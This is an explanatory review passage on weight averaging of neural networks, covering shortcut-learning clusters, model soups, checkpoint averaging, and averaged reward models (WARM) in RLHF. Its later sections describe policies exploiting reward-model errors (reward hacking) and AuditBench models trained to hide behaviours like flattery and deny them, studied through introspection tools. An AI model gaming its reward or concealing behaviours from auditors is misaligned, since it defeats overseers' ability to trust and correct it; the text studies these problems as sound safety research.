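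All 100 networks scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on held-out pairs, and any two networks gave the same label to 93.1 percent of these pairs on average. McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test built to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words, which fails on "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". On pairs where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5 to 55 percent, while guessing would give 50 percent. On pairs that only swap subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent.

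In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues looked at where these 100 networks lie in parameter space. They first measured the MNLI loss along the lines between the five best and five worst networks on the word-overlap test, including the lines within each group. They found loss barriers between good and poor networks, but not within either group.

To compare all pairs, they introduced the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any part of the line between two networks:

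CG(θ₁, θ₂) = max over γ and β of B(γθ₁ + (1 − γ)θ₂, βθ₁ + (1 − β)θ₂), with γ and β between 0 and 1.

B is the ordinary loss barrier between two points. Suppose the loss is 0.5 at both ends of the line, falls to 0.4 a quarter of the way along, returns to 0.5 in the middle, falls to 0.4 again and ends at 0.5. The ordinary barrier is 0, because the loss never exceeds its value at the ends. The convexity gap is 0.1, because the loss rises by that much between the two low points.

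Grouping the networks by this measure produced two clusters, of 88 and 12 networks. Juneja and colleagues repeated the analysis with 100 BERT models fine-tuned on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), where the task is to recognize duplicate questions. The matching stress test is PAWS, in which the questions contain the same words in a different order. The table gives mean accuracy in percent for the first two rows and F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for the last two.

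| Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, held-out pairs | 84.4 | 83.9 |
| HANS, word overlap | 30.1 | 9.6 |
| QQP, held-out pairs | 87.9 | 87.2 |
| PAWS | 43.6 | 42.4 |

The 12 networks in the smaller MNLI cluster treat a sentence almost as an unordered bag of words. Those in the larger cluster take grammar into account but tend to use a different shortcut, assuming that a sentence implies every clause inside it. This assumption fails on "If it rains, the match will end", which does not imply that it rains. Networks in the smaller cluster tended to do better on the test of such sentences. So neither cluster had learned the intended rule, and even the larger one did worse than guessing on the word-overlap test.

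The two clusters also differed in how well their networks learned the original task, QQP. This difference was clearer than the one on PAWS, so the basins may partly separate more successful training runs from less successful ones. A third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, produced almost no barriers. Only one of 48 networks was separated from the others, and it generalized best to sentences from new sources.

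An average of networks from different clusters can land on a barrier and lose accuracy even on ordinary data. Averaging within a cluster is safer but may keep that cluster's shortcut. On the lines between poor networks, the loss on the word-overlap test fell well below its values at both ends, so there were models with lower loss between them that training had not reached. But accuracy did not rise consistently, so much of the improvement in loss may come from networks that are less confident in the same wrong answers.

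An engineer could look for such clusters before averaging, because Juneja and colleagues found that convexity gaps in the training loss alone also predicted performance on the word-overlap test. Measuring these gaps requires no new data, but the gaps alone do not identify the better cluster. More training does not reliably solve the problem either. On QQP, some networks near the boundary moved into the better cluster late in training, but networks near the center of either cluster became more firmly settled there.

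Linear probing, which starts every run with the same trained classifier, largely removed the clusters. Results on the word-overlap test changed only slightly, so networks that are easy to average have not necessarily learned a better rule. Juneja and colleagues also point out that these networks are more alike, so there is less to gain from combining them.

### Do larger models have such basins?

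The evidence is limited. Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, on MNLI. They found no clear clusters and much better results on the word-overlap test. However, the convexity gaps were about as large as for BERT, so the networks were not simply all in one smooth basin.

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that large models sit in basins where small weight changes leave most answers correct. The basins tend to be wider for easier tests. This stability is encouraging for averaging, but it does not show whether models trained with different seeds learn different rules. Nobody seems to have repeated the cluster analysis on today's large language models yet.

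### Averaging hides disagreement

A prediction ensemble produces several predictions for each input that can be compared, while weight averaging leaves only one. Suppose one network assigns a 99 percent probability to a photograph showing a cow, and another assigns 99 percent to a camel. Their mean is 50 percent for each animal, the same as for two networks that each assign 50 percent to both. But the first pair's disagreement shows that two rules which agreed in training now conflict, and an engineer could use it to send the photograph to a person for review.

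A soup's confidence is also less reliable than an ensemble's. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. Wortsman and colleagues compared an ensemble and a soup of the same 20 networks. Because training settings can also affect calibration, they used networks that differed only in their random seeds. The ensemble improved calibration, but the soup did not have the same effect. In an ensemble, conflicting scores partly cancel, which lowers confidence where the members disagree. A soup reproduces this exactly only if the network is linear in its weights. A soup's confidence can be rescaled using held-out data, but a single scaling factor applies equally to familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

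Keeping the ensemble members separate helps only if they disagree on unfamiliar inputs, and ordinary ensembles often don't. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four networks on five classes of CIFAR-10 and showed them photographs from CIFAR-100. Many of the ensembles' predictions had a probability above 90 percent. When the researchers trained the members to disagree on unfamiliar images, most of these probabilities fell below 70 percent, and accuracy on the original classes dropped only from 92 to 91.2 percent.

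### Training networks to be different

If ordinary runs all find the same solution, an engineer can force them to find different ones and then use further information to choose among those. Three methods from 2022 do this.

| Method | How the solutions differ | Unlabeled images | How to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teney and colleagues | They respond to different changes in the input | Natural images, ideally including the new source | Labeled images from a new source, or expert inspection |
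| Diversify and Disambiguate | Their predictions are statistically independent | From the new source | A few labels from the new source, or inspection |
| Agree to Disagree | Their predictions conflict | Unlike the training images | Labels, or no choice if an ensemble is acceptable |

Teney and colleagues compare input gradients, which measure how strongly each part of the input affects a network's output. For two networks with gradients g₁ and g₂, training adds the penalty

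cos²(g₁, g₂) = (g₁ · g₂)² / (|g₁|² |g₂|²),

which is 0 if the gradients are at right angles. In the program for cows and camels, the gradient is simply the pair of weights. The shape program (1, 0) and the background program (0, 1) have a penalty of 0, while the shape program and the mixed program (½, ½) have a penalty of ½. In real images, networks could satisfy this rule by each relying on a few isolated pixels. A second penalty therefore keeps the gradients close to the kinds of variation that occur in natural images, which the method learns from unlabeled examples.

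On the collages, eight such networks included a good one for each of the four pictures. After further fine-tuning, the best network for each picture averaged 84.8 percent accuracy, compared with 62.5 percent for ordinary training and 85.5 percent for networks trained on the test domains. These figures assume that the best network is always chosen, using the test labels. On Camelyon17, the best of 12 classifiers scored 81.6 percent at the new hospital, compared with 68.4 percent for ordinary training. Choosing a good classifier there may take few labels, because accuracy on 1 percent of the hospital's images (fewer than 1,000) almost perfectly predicted accuracy on all of them.

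Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train several classifiers, called heads, on one shared network. Every head must fit the training labels, and each pair of heads should have low mutual information on unlabeled images from the new source:

Σ p(a, b) ln[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

where p(a, b) is the share of images that one head labels a and the other labels b. If two heads always agree, and half of the images are cows, the mutual information is ln 2, or about 0.69. It is also 0.69 if they always give opposite answers, since both would still be using the same feature. If shape and background are unrelated in the new photographs, a shape head and a background head have a mutual information of 0. The heads then disagree on some photographs, such as the cow in the desert, and a person labels a few of these to decide which head is right.

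Lee and colleagues tested this by training networks on photographs in which every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land, then measuring accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. An ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8 percent. Using labels from the new source to choose the better of the two raised this only to 36.0 percent, because neither had learned to recognize the birds well. When they trained two heads to differ and chose between them with labels, the chosen head scored 82.4 percent. Labels therefore help only if at least one candidate has learned the right rule.

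Agree to Disagree trains its networks one after the other. The first is an ordinary network. The second has to fit the same labels but pays a penalty on each unlabeled image where the two agree. With p₁ and p₂ for the probabilities that the networks give to "cow", the penalty is

−ln[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂].

If both networks give a cow a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 1.71. If the second gives it 0.1 instead, the penalty is about 0.20. The next table shows the accuracy, in percent, of the better of two networks. The unlabeled images came from the test source in the second column and from a different source in the third.

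| Test | Ordinary training | Unlabeled test images | Other unlabeled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars and trucks paired with digits | 50.0 | 73.3 | 58.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3 | 93.1 | 88.8 |
| OfficeHome, photographs | 50.4–51.7 | 51.1 | 51.7 |

The method helped most where there was a strong shortcut to avoid, and hardly at all on OfficeHome. It can also fail if the unlabeled images look very different from the training images, because the second network may then learn to tell the two sets apart and disagree with the first network on the unlabeled set, without learning a new feature.

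*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) shows that the results of both disagreement methods varied with how strongly the shortcut still predicted the label in the unlabeled images, and with the architecture and pretraining. For Agree to Disagree, the best choice on one data set was not necessarily the best on another.

### Can the resulting networks still be averaged?

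Whether the solutions' weights can be averaged depends on how much of the network they share. Linear heads on one shared network are easy to average, because averaging their weights is the same as averaging their scores. This also applies to the linear classifiers that Teney and colleagues trained on Camelyon17. For the collages, they trained full networks from different random starting weights, which usually rules out weight averaging.

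Agree to Disagree trains a separate network for each solution. Even if these networks start from the same pretrained weights, pushing them toward different features could put them in different basins. Lubana and colleagues show that networks without a linear connection rely on different mechanisms, but networks that rely on different mechanisms may sometimes still be linearly connected.

Where averaging is possible, it can defeat the purpose of the method, just as averaging the shape and background programs loses the right answer for the cow in the desert. Pagliardini and colleagues saw a mild version of this with prediction ensembles. On Camelyon17, the better of their two networks scored 93.1 percent and the ensemble of both scored 91.9 percent. On OfficeHome, which has no single dominant shortcut, the ensemble scored 52.7 percent and the better network 51.1 percent. On the collages, ordinary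 ensembling of the different networks failed completely. Instead of ensembling the networks they had selected, Teney and colleagues trained a new network on images that showed only the parts those networks used.

Distillation, which trains one network to imitate another, can also pass on a good solution without averaging. Yang and Park tried it on Pythia language models with different pretraining seeds, which have no shared starting point. They fine-tuned a weak version with 410 million parameters while training its internal features to match those of a strong version. Matching features at the two best layers raised the weak version's accuracy on questions that combine two facts from 27.8 percent to between 47 and 56 percent. However, identifying the strong version first required the answers to such questions.

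Averaging is therefore more useful after an engineer has selected a network than before. The engineer could fine-tune the selected network several times and average the results. They would need to test the fine-tuned networks on examples where the rules conflict, because the original training data still don't favor the right rule, and fine-tuning could lose it.

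## Does it work for language models and other tasks?

Weight averaging also helps language models, speech recognizers and robot controllers, but few studies outside image classification test it on unfamiliar inputs. Most studies of language models measure scores on standard benchmarks, where averaging mainly removes noise from training. The clearest gain in robustness comes from robot control, where developers averaged a fine-tuned network's weights with its weights before fine-tuning.

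### Text classifiers

Wortsman and colleagues repeated their soup experiment on four text tasks: recognizing paraphrases (MRPC), deciding whether one sentence implies another (RTE), judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) and telling positive film reviews from negative ones (SST-2). For each task, they fine-tuned BERT and T5, another pretrained language model, 32 times each, choosing the learning rate, batch size, training length and seed at random. The table shows the scores of the base-sized models. The best possible score on every task is 100.

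| Network | MRPC | RTE | CoLA | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, best single network | 88.3 | 61.0 | 59.1 | 92.5 |
| BERT, greedy soup | 88.3 | 61.7 | 59.1 | 93.0 |
| T5, best single network | 91.8 | 78.3 | 58.8 | 94.6 |
| T5, greedy soup | 92.4 | 79.1 | 60.2 | 94.7 |

The gains range from 0 to 0.7 points for BERT and from 0.1 to 1.4 points for T5. The published table lists T5's gain on CoLA as 0.4, but the two scores differ by 1.4. Across five versions of the two models, the greedy soup beat the best single network in 10 of 20 cases and tied with it in the other 10. Some gains come from very few examples. BERT's 0.7-point gain on RTE, for instance, amounts to two of 277 sentence pairs.

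The mean gain over all 20 cases is about 0.4 points, compared with 0.65 points for the small CLIP model on ImageNet. Wortsman and colleagues suspect that the text networks were too similar, because their image experiments also varied the distortions applied to the training images. The learning rates, which spanned a factor of 1,000, may also have reduced the gains. No uniform soup beat the best single network. BERT's uniform soup scored 0 on CoLA, so the greedy rule probably had few compatible networks to choose from. Text classifiers can also end up in separate basins even when they share a starting point.

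The experiment did not include shifted data, on which the soup of CLIP networks had gained 2.92 points, so it cannot show whether soups make text classifiers more robust.

### Checkpoints from pretraining

Developers of large language models more often average checkpoints from a single pretraining run. Many keep the learning rate constant for most of the run and lower it only at the end. As in SWA, averaging checkpoints from the constant phase can bring the model closer to the middle of a low-loss region before the final decay.

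Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, tested weight averaging at ByteDance on models with up to 200 billion parameters. They usually took a simple average of ten checkpoints. The checkpoints were about 8 billion tokens (short pieces of text) apart for a 13-billion-parameter model and about 80 billion tokens apart for a 100-billion-parameter model. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, averaging raised the smaller model's score from 31.1 to 36.6 and the larger model's from 54.3 to 61.6.

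Li and colleagues compared averaging with lowering the learning rate by splitting a run of the smaller model after 1.4 trillion tokens. One branch kept the rate constant for another 250 billion tokens, and the other lowered it. Averaged checkpoints from the constant branch clearly outperformed the other branch at first, but later the two were about equal.

Li and colleagues explain the benefit by treating the loss near its minimum as a quadratic bowl. For k checkpoints θ₁, …, θₖ, their formula can be rearranged to

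mean loss of the checkpoints − loss of their average ≈ (1/2k²) Σ (θᵢ − θⱼ)ᵀ H (θᵢ − θⱼ),

where H holds the second derivatives of the loss and the sum runs over all pairs of checkpoints. The right-hand side is never negative in a bowl, and it grows with the squared distances between the checkpoints. Suppose the loss is θ² for a single weight, and two checkpoints lie at 1 and −0.6. Their mean loss is 0.68, but their average lies at 0.2 and has a loss of only 0.04. If a lower learning rate brings the checkpoints to 0.1 and −0.06, their mean loss is already below 0.01 and averaging has almost nothing left to remove.

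NVIDIA saw this pattern in a much longer run. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion parameters, pretrained on 25 trillion tokens. The developers averaged the checkpoints from the latest 125, 250 or 500 billion tokens and reported the best of the three averages at each point. While the learning rate was constant, this average beat the latest checkpoint by 2 to 4 points over 12 benchmarks. The advantage shrank once the rate began to fall and had largely disappeared by the end. The reported gains are also slightly too high, because the developers chose the best average by its benchmark scores.

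Even a temporary advantage is useful, because developers want to know during training how good the finished model will be. Without averaging, they would have to branch off extra runs with a falling learning rate to find out. NVIDIA estimates that avoiding these runs could save about 16 percent of the pretraining compute. Li and colleagues also used an average of three earlier checkpoints to restart a small model whose training had collapsed.

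Developers disagree about whether to release the averaged model. NVIDIA's final base model was an average over 500 billion tokens of training, and the base model in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) is a weighted average of the last six checkpoints. But *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports only small gains after lowering the learning rate and does not adopt averaging by default. The benefit may also not last through later training. When Li and colleagues continued training from an averaged model, it ended up about as good as one that continued from an ordinary checkpoint. After supervised fine-tuning, the gains were inconsistent.

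The simplest form of the error-cancellation explanation also applies to these models, since checkpoints deviate in different directions and averaging reduces the deviations. None of these studies tests the other half of the explanation, that averaging helps more on inputs unlike the training data. Their benchmarks cover general knowledge, mathematics and programming, which are also prominent in the pretraining data, and they don't compare the gains on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

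### Choosing experts by benchmark category

Finished language models can be averaged too, if they share a pretrained model. Maiti, Budhiraja and colleagues (2025), in *Souper-Model*, a study from Meta, choose the members by their strengths on different parts of a benchmark:

1. Collect the scores of many models in every category of the benchmark.
2. For each pair of categories, compute the correlation between the scores. A low correlation means that models good at one are not necessarily good at the other.
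3. For each category that correlates weakly with some other category, pick the best model.
4. Try weights from 0.1 to 0.9 for the chosen models, in steps of 0.1, and keep the combination with the highest mean score.

The main test was the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which measures how well language models call software functions. Its categories with several rounds of conversation correlated with each other at 0.96 to 0.98, but one of them correlated at only 0.07 with a category of requests from real users. The table shows accuracy in percent on this benchmark, on school mathematics problems in several languages (MGSM) and on a test with very long texts (∞Bench).

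| Model | Function calling, 70 billion parameters | Function calling, 8 billion | MGSM | ∞Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 78.56 | 72.37 | 50.9 | 27.44 |
| Equal average of all candidates | 68.33 | 69.80 | 47.0 | 27.44 |
| Equal average of chosen models | 78.40 | 74.01 | 47.8 | 27.85 |
| Weighted average of chosen models | 80.68 | 76.50 | 51.7 | 28.00 |

The weights were 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 for the large function-calling models and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the small ones, with the strongest single model weighted most in both cases. Equal averaging of all the candidates did worse than the best single model in three of the four tests. Among the four large function-calling models, leaving out one that scored 62.32 percent raised the equal average from 68.33 to 78.40 percent. The three chosen models still included the weakest candidate, which scored only 54.49 percent, so a model's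 own score poorly predicts what it adds to an average. On ∞Bench, all five candidates came from similar training data, and averaging them did not hurt performance.

These gains probably overstate what the method would achieve on new questions. With three models, step 4 tries 36 sets of weights, and Maiti and colleagues kept the set that scored best on the benchmark itself. They acknowledge this, explaining that the benchmarks have no separate validation questions. They also tested the small function-calling average on other benchmarks. It scored 38.9 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, while none of its members scored above 34.2 percent. It did worse than its best member at following instructions and understanding long texts. These results are evidence against severe overfitting to function calling, but they don't test how well function calling holds up when the inputs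 change.

A larger comparison avoids most of the selection problem because the checkpoints to average were chosen at random, not by score. About 500 individual checkpoints had a mean accuracy of 49.85 percent on function calling, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. About 100 averages of checkpoints had a mean of 52.75 percent and a standard deviation of 3.9 points. Averaging therefore improved the typical result and made it slightly more predictable.

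### Averaging for one task and merging several tasks

Researchers use the term "model merging" for two different aims, which *WSM* (2025) separates clearly. One is to reduce the random noise in models trained for the same task, and the other is to combine the skills of models trained for different tasks. Both can start from the same formula,

θ₀ + λ(D₁ + … + Dₙ),

where θ₀ is the pretrained model and Dᵢ is the change that fine-tuning made in model i. With λ = 1/n, the result is the plain average.

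The earlier explanation of which features survive averaging also applies here, because a plain average shrinks any change that only one model made. This helps when all the models learned the same task, since such a change is often an accident of one training run. But when one model learned to translate and another learned to program, averaging may shrink the changes that gave each model its skill.

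Methods for combining skills are designed to protect such changes. DARE deletes most of each model's changes at random and scales up the rest to compensate. TIES deletes the smallest changes and resolves conflicts where the models changed a parameter in opposite directions. Li and colleagues cite a case in which using DARE to combine a general assistant with a model trained on mathematics raised the assistant's score on school mathematics problems from 2.2 to 66.3. The assistant gained a new skill, whereas a soup usually makes a model a little better at what its members can already do.

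TIES and DARE can fail on models that share a task. When Maiti and colleagues applied them to the small function-calling models, accuracy fell to about 44 percent, although each model had scored at least 67 percent on its own. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) reports a similar problem with checkpoints from one run, where TIES did worse than the last checkpoint alone. The proposed explanation is that such checkpoints contain strongly correlated updates instead of independent skills, so a plain average suits them better.

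### Robots in new surroundings

Robot control is a stricter test of robustness, because even a new tablecloth or camera angle can make a robot fail. In *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) started with a network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot arm movements and had been pretrained on many tasks. They fine-tuned it on about 50 demonstrations of wiping a whiteboard or about 100 of putting plates into a rack, all recorded in one place. Their method, RETAIN, then averages the weights of the fine-tuned and pretrained networks, using the same formula as WiSE-FT.

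For each task, the researchers prepared three scenes with changes such as new objects, backgrounds or camera views. They used one scene to choose α, the share of the fine-tuned network, from 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and tested that choice in the other two. Ordinary fine-tuning methods succeeded in 70 to 80 percent of attempts in the original setting but averaged only 30 to 50 percent in the new scenes. RETAIN succeeded in more than 60 percent of attempts with the plates and almost 80 percent with the whiteboard. It also did about as well as the pretrained network on 44 other tasks.

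The gain seems to come from knowledge in the pretrained network, as it did for CLIP. Yadav and colleagues compared three networks pretrained on increasing amounts of robot data, the smallest on 20,000 recordings. With more pretraining data, averaging helped more in new scenes, but the amount made little difference in the original scene. Averaging also helped less in a simulator, where the pretrained network had seen only 5,300 recordings.

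Unlike CLIP, the pretrained robot network was not already good at the new tasks. In the simulator, mixtures too close to it had a success rate near zero, so a low α is riskier than with CLIP. Averaging only the language-model part of the network, while the vision and movement parts kept their fine-tuned weights, worked about as well as averaging all of it. This suggests that much of the useful general knowledge is in the language part.

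### Speech from independent sources

Fine-tuning can improve a speech recognizer's leaderboard score while making it less accurate on other recordings. In *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution*, Gündüz (2026) fine-tuned a version of the speech model Whisper on 997 hours of Turkish. The fine-tuned model ranked first on a public test with media recordings, with a word error rate of 9.0 percent, compared with 11.9 percent for the best unmodified model. On a private set of noisy recordings, its error rate was 12.8 percent, compared with 11.9 percent for the model it started from. The starting model also did better when another team tested the models on 100 sentences under 20 sound conditions.

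Gündüz then rebuilt the procedure with a larger starting model, different training data and an average of checkpoints from one run. On an independent Turkish test, the new model had an error rate of 8.16 percent and its unmodified starting model 8.26 percent. The difference is within the margin of error, so the new procedure avoided most of the earlier damage but did not clearly improve robustness. Averaging was the best option tested within this run, but the larger model and the new data may explain much of the recovery.

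*Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (2026) reports a character error rate of 7.81 percent after fine-tuning and averaging, compared with 15.26 percent for an official baseline, but this comparison does not separate the effects of the two steps. Gündüz cites an earlier experiment that isolates averaging more directly. Averaging fine-tuned versions of Whisper helped the large version substantially, but it reduced the error rate of a version with a much smaller decoder only from 20.8 to 20.3 percent.

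The Turkish work also shows that a test set built from the same sources as the training data can mislead the person choosing a model. On Gündüz's internal test, which was built this way, a fine-tuned model had an error rate of 7.5 percent, against 7.8 percent for the best unmodified model. Recordings that someone else collected would be a safer basis for choosing checkpoints or averaging weights.

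### Averaged models as training examples

Averaged networks can also be useful as training data. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) is about introspectors, small add-ons that make a fine-tuned language model describe what fine-tuning has taught it. An auditor could use one to look for hidden behavior. To train an introspector, researchers attach it to many fine-tuned models and reward it for describing each one correctly. They rarely have enough models, so the introspector memorizes them.

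WaXup creates more examples by averaging pairs of fine-tuned models, using random mixing weights. For a complex behavior, the correct answer for an average combines the descriptions of both originals. This relies on linear mode connectivity. Two models fine-tuned from the same starting point can be mixed into a working model that shows some of both behaviors, so the new example has a meaningful answer. The method does not depend on canceling errors, and the introspector itself is not an average.

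Boëlle and colleagues tested the introspectors on models fine-tuned in unfamiliar ways, with different learning rates, training lengths or numbers of trainable parameters. Introspectors trained with WaXup described these models better than those trained without averaged models, and their advantage generally grew as the test models differed more from the training models. Adding random noise to the weights instead did not help, so the benefit does not come merely from more varied inputs.

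The hardest test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have concerning behaviors, such as flattery, and were further trained to deny them. WaXup raised the share of answers that identified the behavior by 4.7 percentage points, a relative improvement of 31 percent. The gain was 7.3 points for one training method but only 0.36 points for the most difficult one. Boëlle and colleagues suspect that the models trained with that method were too different from the training examples. Averaging cannot supply examples of a behavior that none of the original models has, because it only mixes known behaviors in new proportions.

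## Can averaging make reward models harder to exploit?

A reward model scores the outputs of another model, the policy, and training pushes the policy toward high scores. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the policy often exploits them, so its scores rise while its outputs get worse. In experiments on text summaries, averaging the weights of several reward models delayed this reward hacking and produced better policies before it set in. But averaging doesn't correct mistakes that all the reward models share, and such mistakes are more common when the models come from the same pretrained network, as weight averaging requires.

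### Learning a score from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with pairs of answers. A language model writes two answers to a prompt x, and a person or another AI system picks the better one. The reward model is usually a copy of a language model with a new last layer, which returns a single number r(x, y) for an answer y. Its training relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

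P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

If y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the other, the loss for the pair is

−ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

Suppose the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1. The model then gives the judge's choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change the probability or the loss, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

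The labels are also noisy. Ramé and colleagues cite a figure that the people who labeled data for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. Labelers who are tired or unsure may rely on simple criteria such as length, bullet points or politeness, and a reward model can learn these instead of quality.

### Optimization changes the data

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection, in which the policy writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. It usually maximizes

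mean reward − β · KL(policy, initial policy),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, computed here from the probabilities that the two models give to whole answers. The number β sets the penalty for moving away from the initial policy. In best-of-N selection, the divergence is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.2 for N = 8 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. In reinforcement learning, it can reach several hundred. Researchers often plot the quality of the answers against this divergence to compare reward models at the same distance from the initial policy.

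As reinforcement learning changes the policy, its answers become less like those the reward model was trained on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that this can cause errors even with unlimited training data. If the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, training finds the best approximation for the initial policy's answers, which is generally not the best one for a later policy's answers. This resembles the structural failures described at the start, which averaging can't fix.

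Underspecification adds a second problem, which averaging can reduce. Suppose the better summary in every training pair is both more accurate and longer. One reward model might score accuracy and another might score length, and both would rank all the training pairs correctly. But a policy trained on the second model could raise its reward by padding its summaries. The mean of the two models still rewards length, but only half as much. For length, this has the same effect as doubling the penalty β, so the policy gains less from padding.

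### Equal accuracy, different scores

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much equally accurate reward models disagree. They pretrained the language model T5 five times with different seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data. On held-out pairs of Reddit summaries, the 25 reward models of the largest size averaged 71.4 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

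The researchers then used one reward model to select the best of N summaries and scored those it selected with the other reward models. The table gives the mean scores for the largest models.

| Summaries to choose from | Score from the selecting model | Models with the same pretraining | Models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 2.16 | 2.00 | 1.81 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

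When the selecting model chose from 64 summaries, the score it gave rose by 2.21 points. The gain was 89 percent as large when measured by other models from the same pretraining run, and 76 percent as large when measured by models from different runs. Two models from the same pretraining run chose the same summary out of the 64 in 43 percent of cases, compared with 26 percent for two models from different runs. The models' rankings of the policy's summaries diverged further during reinforcement learning, especially when the penalty was weak.

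Part of the apparent improvement therefore exists only in the scores of the model used for selection. Averaging might remove that part, as long as the other models' scores don't contain the same error.

### WARM step by step

Ramé and colleagues introduced weight averaging for reward models with a method called WARM (weight averaged reward models). They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, using a small language model, PaLM-XXS, as follows:

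1. Fine-tune the pretrained model on good summaries for 12,000 steps, and save checkpoints after 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 steps.
2. Use linear probing to train a new last layer that returns a single score. All runs share this layer.
3. Start ten reward-model runs from the saved checkpoints, with different learning rates, dropout rates and orders of the preference data. Train each for 10,000 steps.
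4. Rank the ten reward models by their accuracy on shifted pairs, and average the weights of the best M.

Starting the runs from different checkpoints makes them more varied. Ramé and colleagues call this "Baklava", after the diamond shape the runs form in their diagram as they branch out from one path and then merge. It serves the same purpose as the auxiliary tasks in Model Ratatouille but needs no extra training, because the checkpoints come from a run that the engineer needs anyway. If the checkpoints are too early, however, the reward models become much less accurate.

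Ramé and colleagues also tried averaging checkpoints from a single reward-model run, but this helped less. Early checkpoints were too inaccurate, and later ones were too similar.

Step 4 requires labeled summaries from new sources. The shifted pairs came from various policies, including some already trained with reinforcement learning, so they resembled the outputs that the reward models would later score. An AI system can label such pairs cheaply, but a team that relies on human labels may not have them. Ramé and colleagues chose their best single reward model in the same way, so the comparison is fair in this respect.

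### Selecting summaries

Ramé and colleagues measured the control reward, which is the score from PaLM-XS, a larger reward model that was pretrained separately. This model identifies the better summary in 80.1 percent of the shifted pairs. They also had a much larger language model, PaLM-L, choose between two summaries. They gave it each pair in both orders, because a model's choice can depend on which summary comes first.

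For best-of-N selection, one policy wrote 8 summaries for each of 15,000 posts, and another wrote 1,000 summaries for each of 1,000 posts. A weight average of two reward models consistently selected summaries with higher control reward than the two best single models or a prediction ensemble of the two did. An average of six did better still. The same was true when a quarter of the training labels were wrong.

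PaLM-L preferred summaries selected by WARM to randomly chosen ones in up to 92.5 percent of comparisons. Most of this benefit comes from selecting summaries with a reward model rather than from averaging. With correct training labels, summaries selected by single models or by the ensemble still won roughly 40 to 50 percent of comparisons with those selected by the average of six models.

Picking a single reward model is hard. In one of these tests, the model that ranked second on the shifted pairs selected better summaries than the one that ranked first. An engineer can average the two instead of guessing which to use.

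### Training policies

The differences were larger in reinforcement learning. Ramé and colleagues trained PaLM-XS policies on the scores of a single reward model, a prediction ensemble of two, or a weight average of two, six or ten. The control reward first rose and later collapsed, even though the policies were still training to increase their own reward. With more reward models in the weight average, the control reward peaked higher and collapsed later. It was also higher at the same divergence from the initial policy, so the gain did not come only from the policy changing more slowly.

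The best policy was trained for 3,500 steps with the average of six reward models. PaLM-L preferred its summaries to those of the initial policy in 99.8 percent of cases, and to those of a policy trained for 3,000 steps with the best single reward model in 79.4 percent.

Averaging ten reward models delayed the collapse further but did not improve the best result. Ramé and colleagues suspect that the four additional models were too inaccurate, since they ranked lowest on the shifted pairs. The delay still gives an engineer more time to stop training before quality falls, but none of these averages made the reward safe to optimize indefinitely.

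Ramé and colleagues also suggest that averaging makes the reward smoother, so that small changes to a summary cause smaller jumps in its score. Smooth rewards are easier for reinforcement learning to use, which could explain why small gains in accuracy led to large gains for the policy. They did not measure smoothness directly.

### What the 79.4 percent measures

PaLM-L had also labeled the pairs on which the reward models trained, so the win rate measures how well a policy matches PaLM-L's preferences. That is a fair test of whether averaging reduces errors in learning those preferences, but it can't detect errors in the preferences themselves. If PaLM-L tended to favor long summaries, for example, a policy that wrote them would do well in both training and evaluation. Earlier research had found that labels produced this way agree well with human judgments, but Ramé and colleagues did not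 have people compare the final policies.

The comparison may also favor WARM slightly. Both policies were trained with the same penalty, β = 0.003, although Ramé and colleagues found that a single reward model needs a stronger penalty than WARM does. A single model with its own best penalty would be harder to beat. Still, needing a weaker penalty is itself an advantage of WARM, since the policy can move further from its starting point before quality drops.

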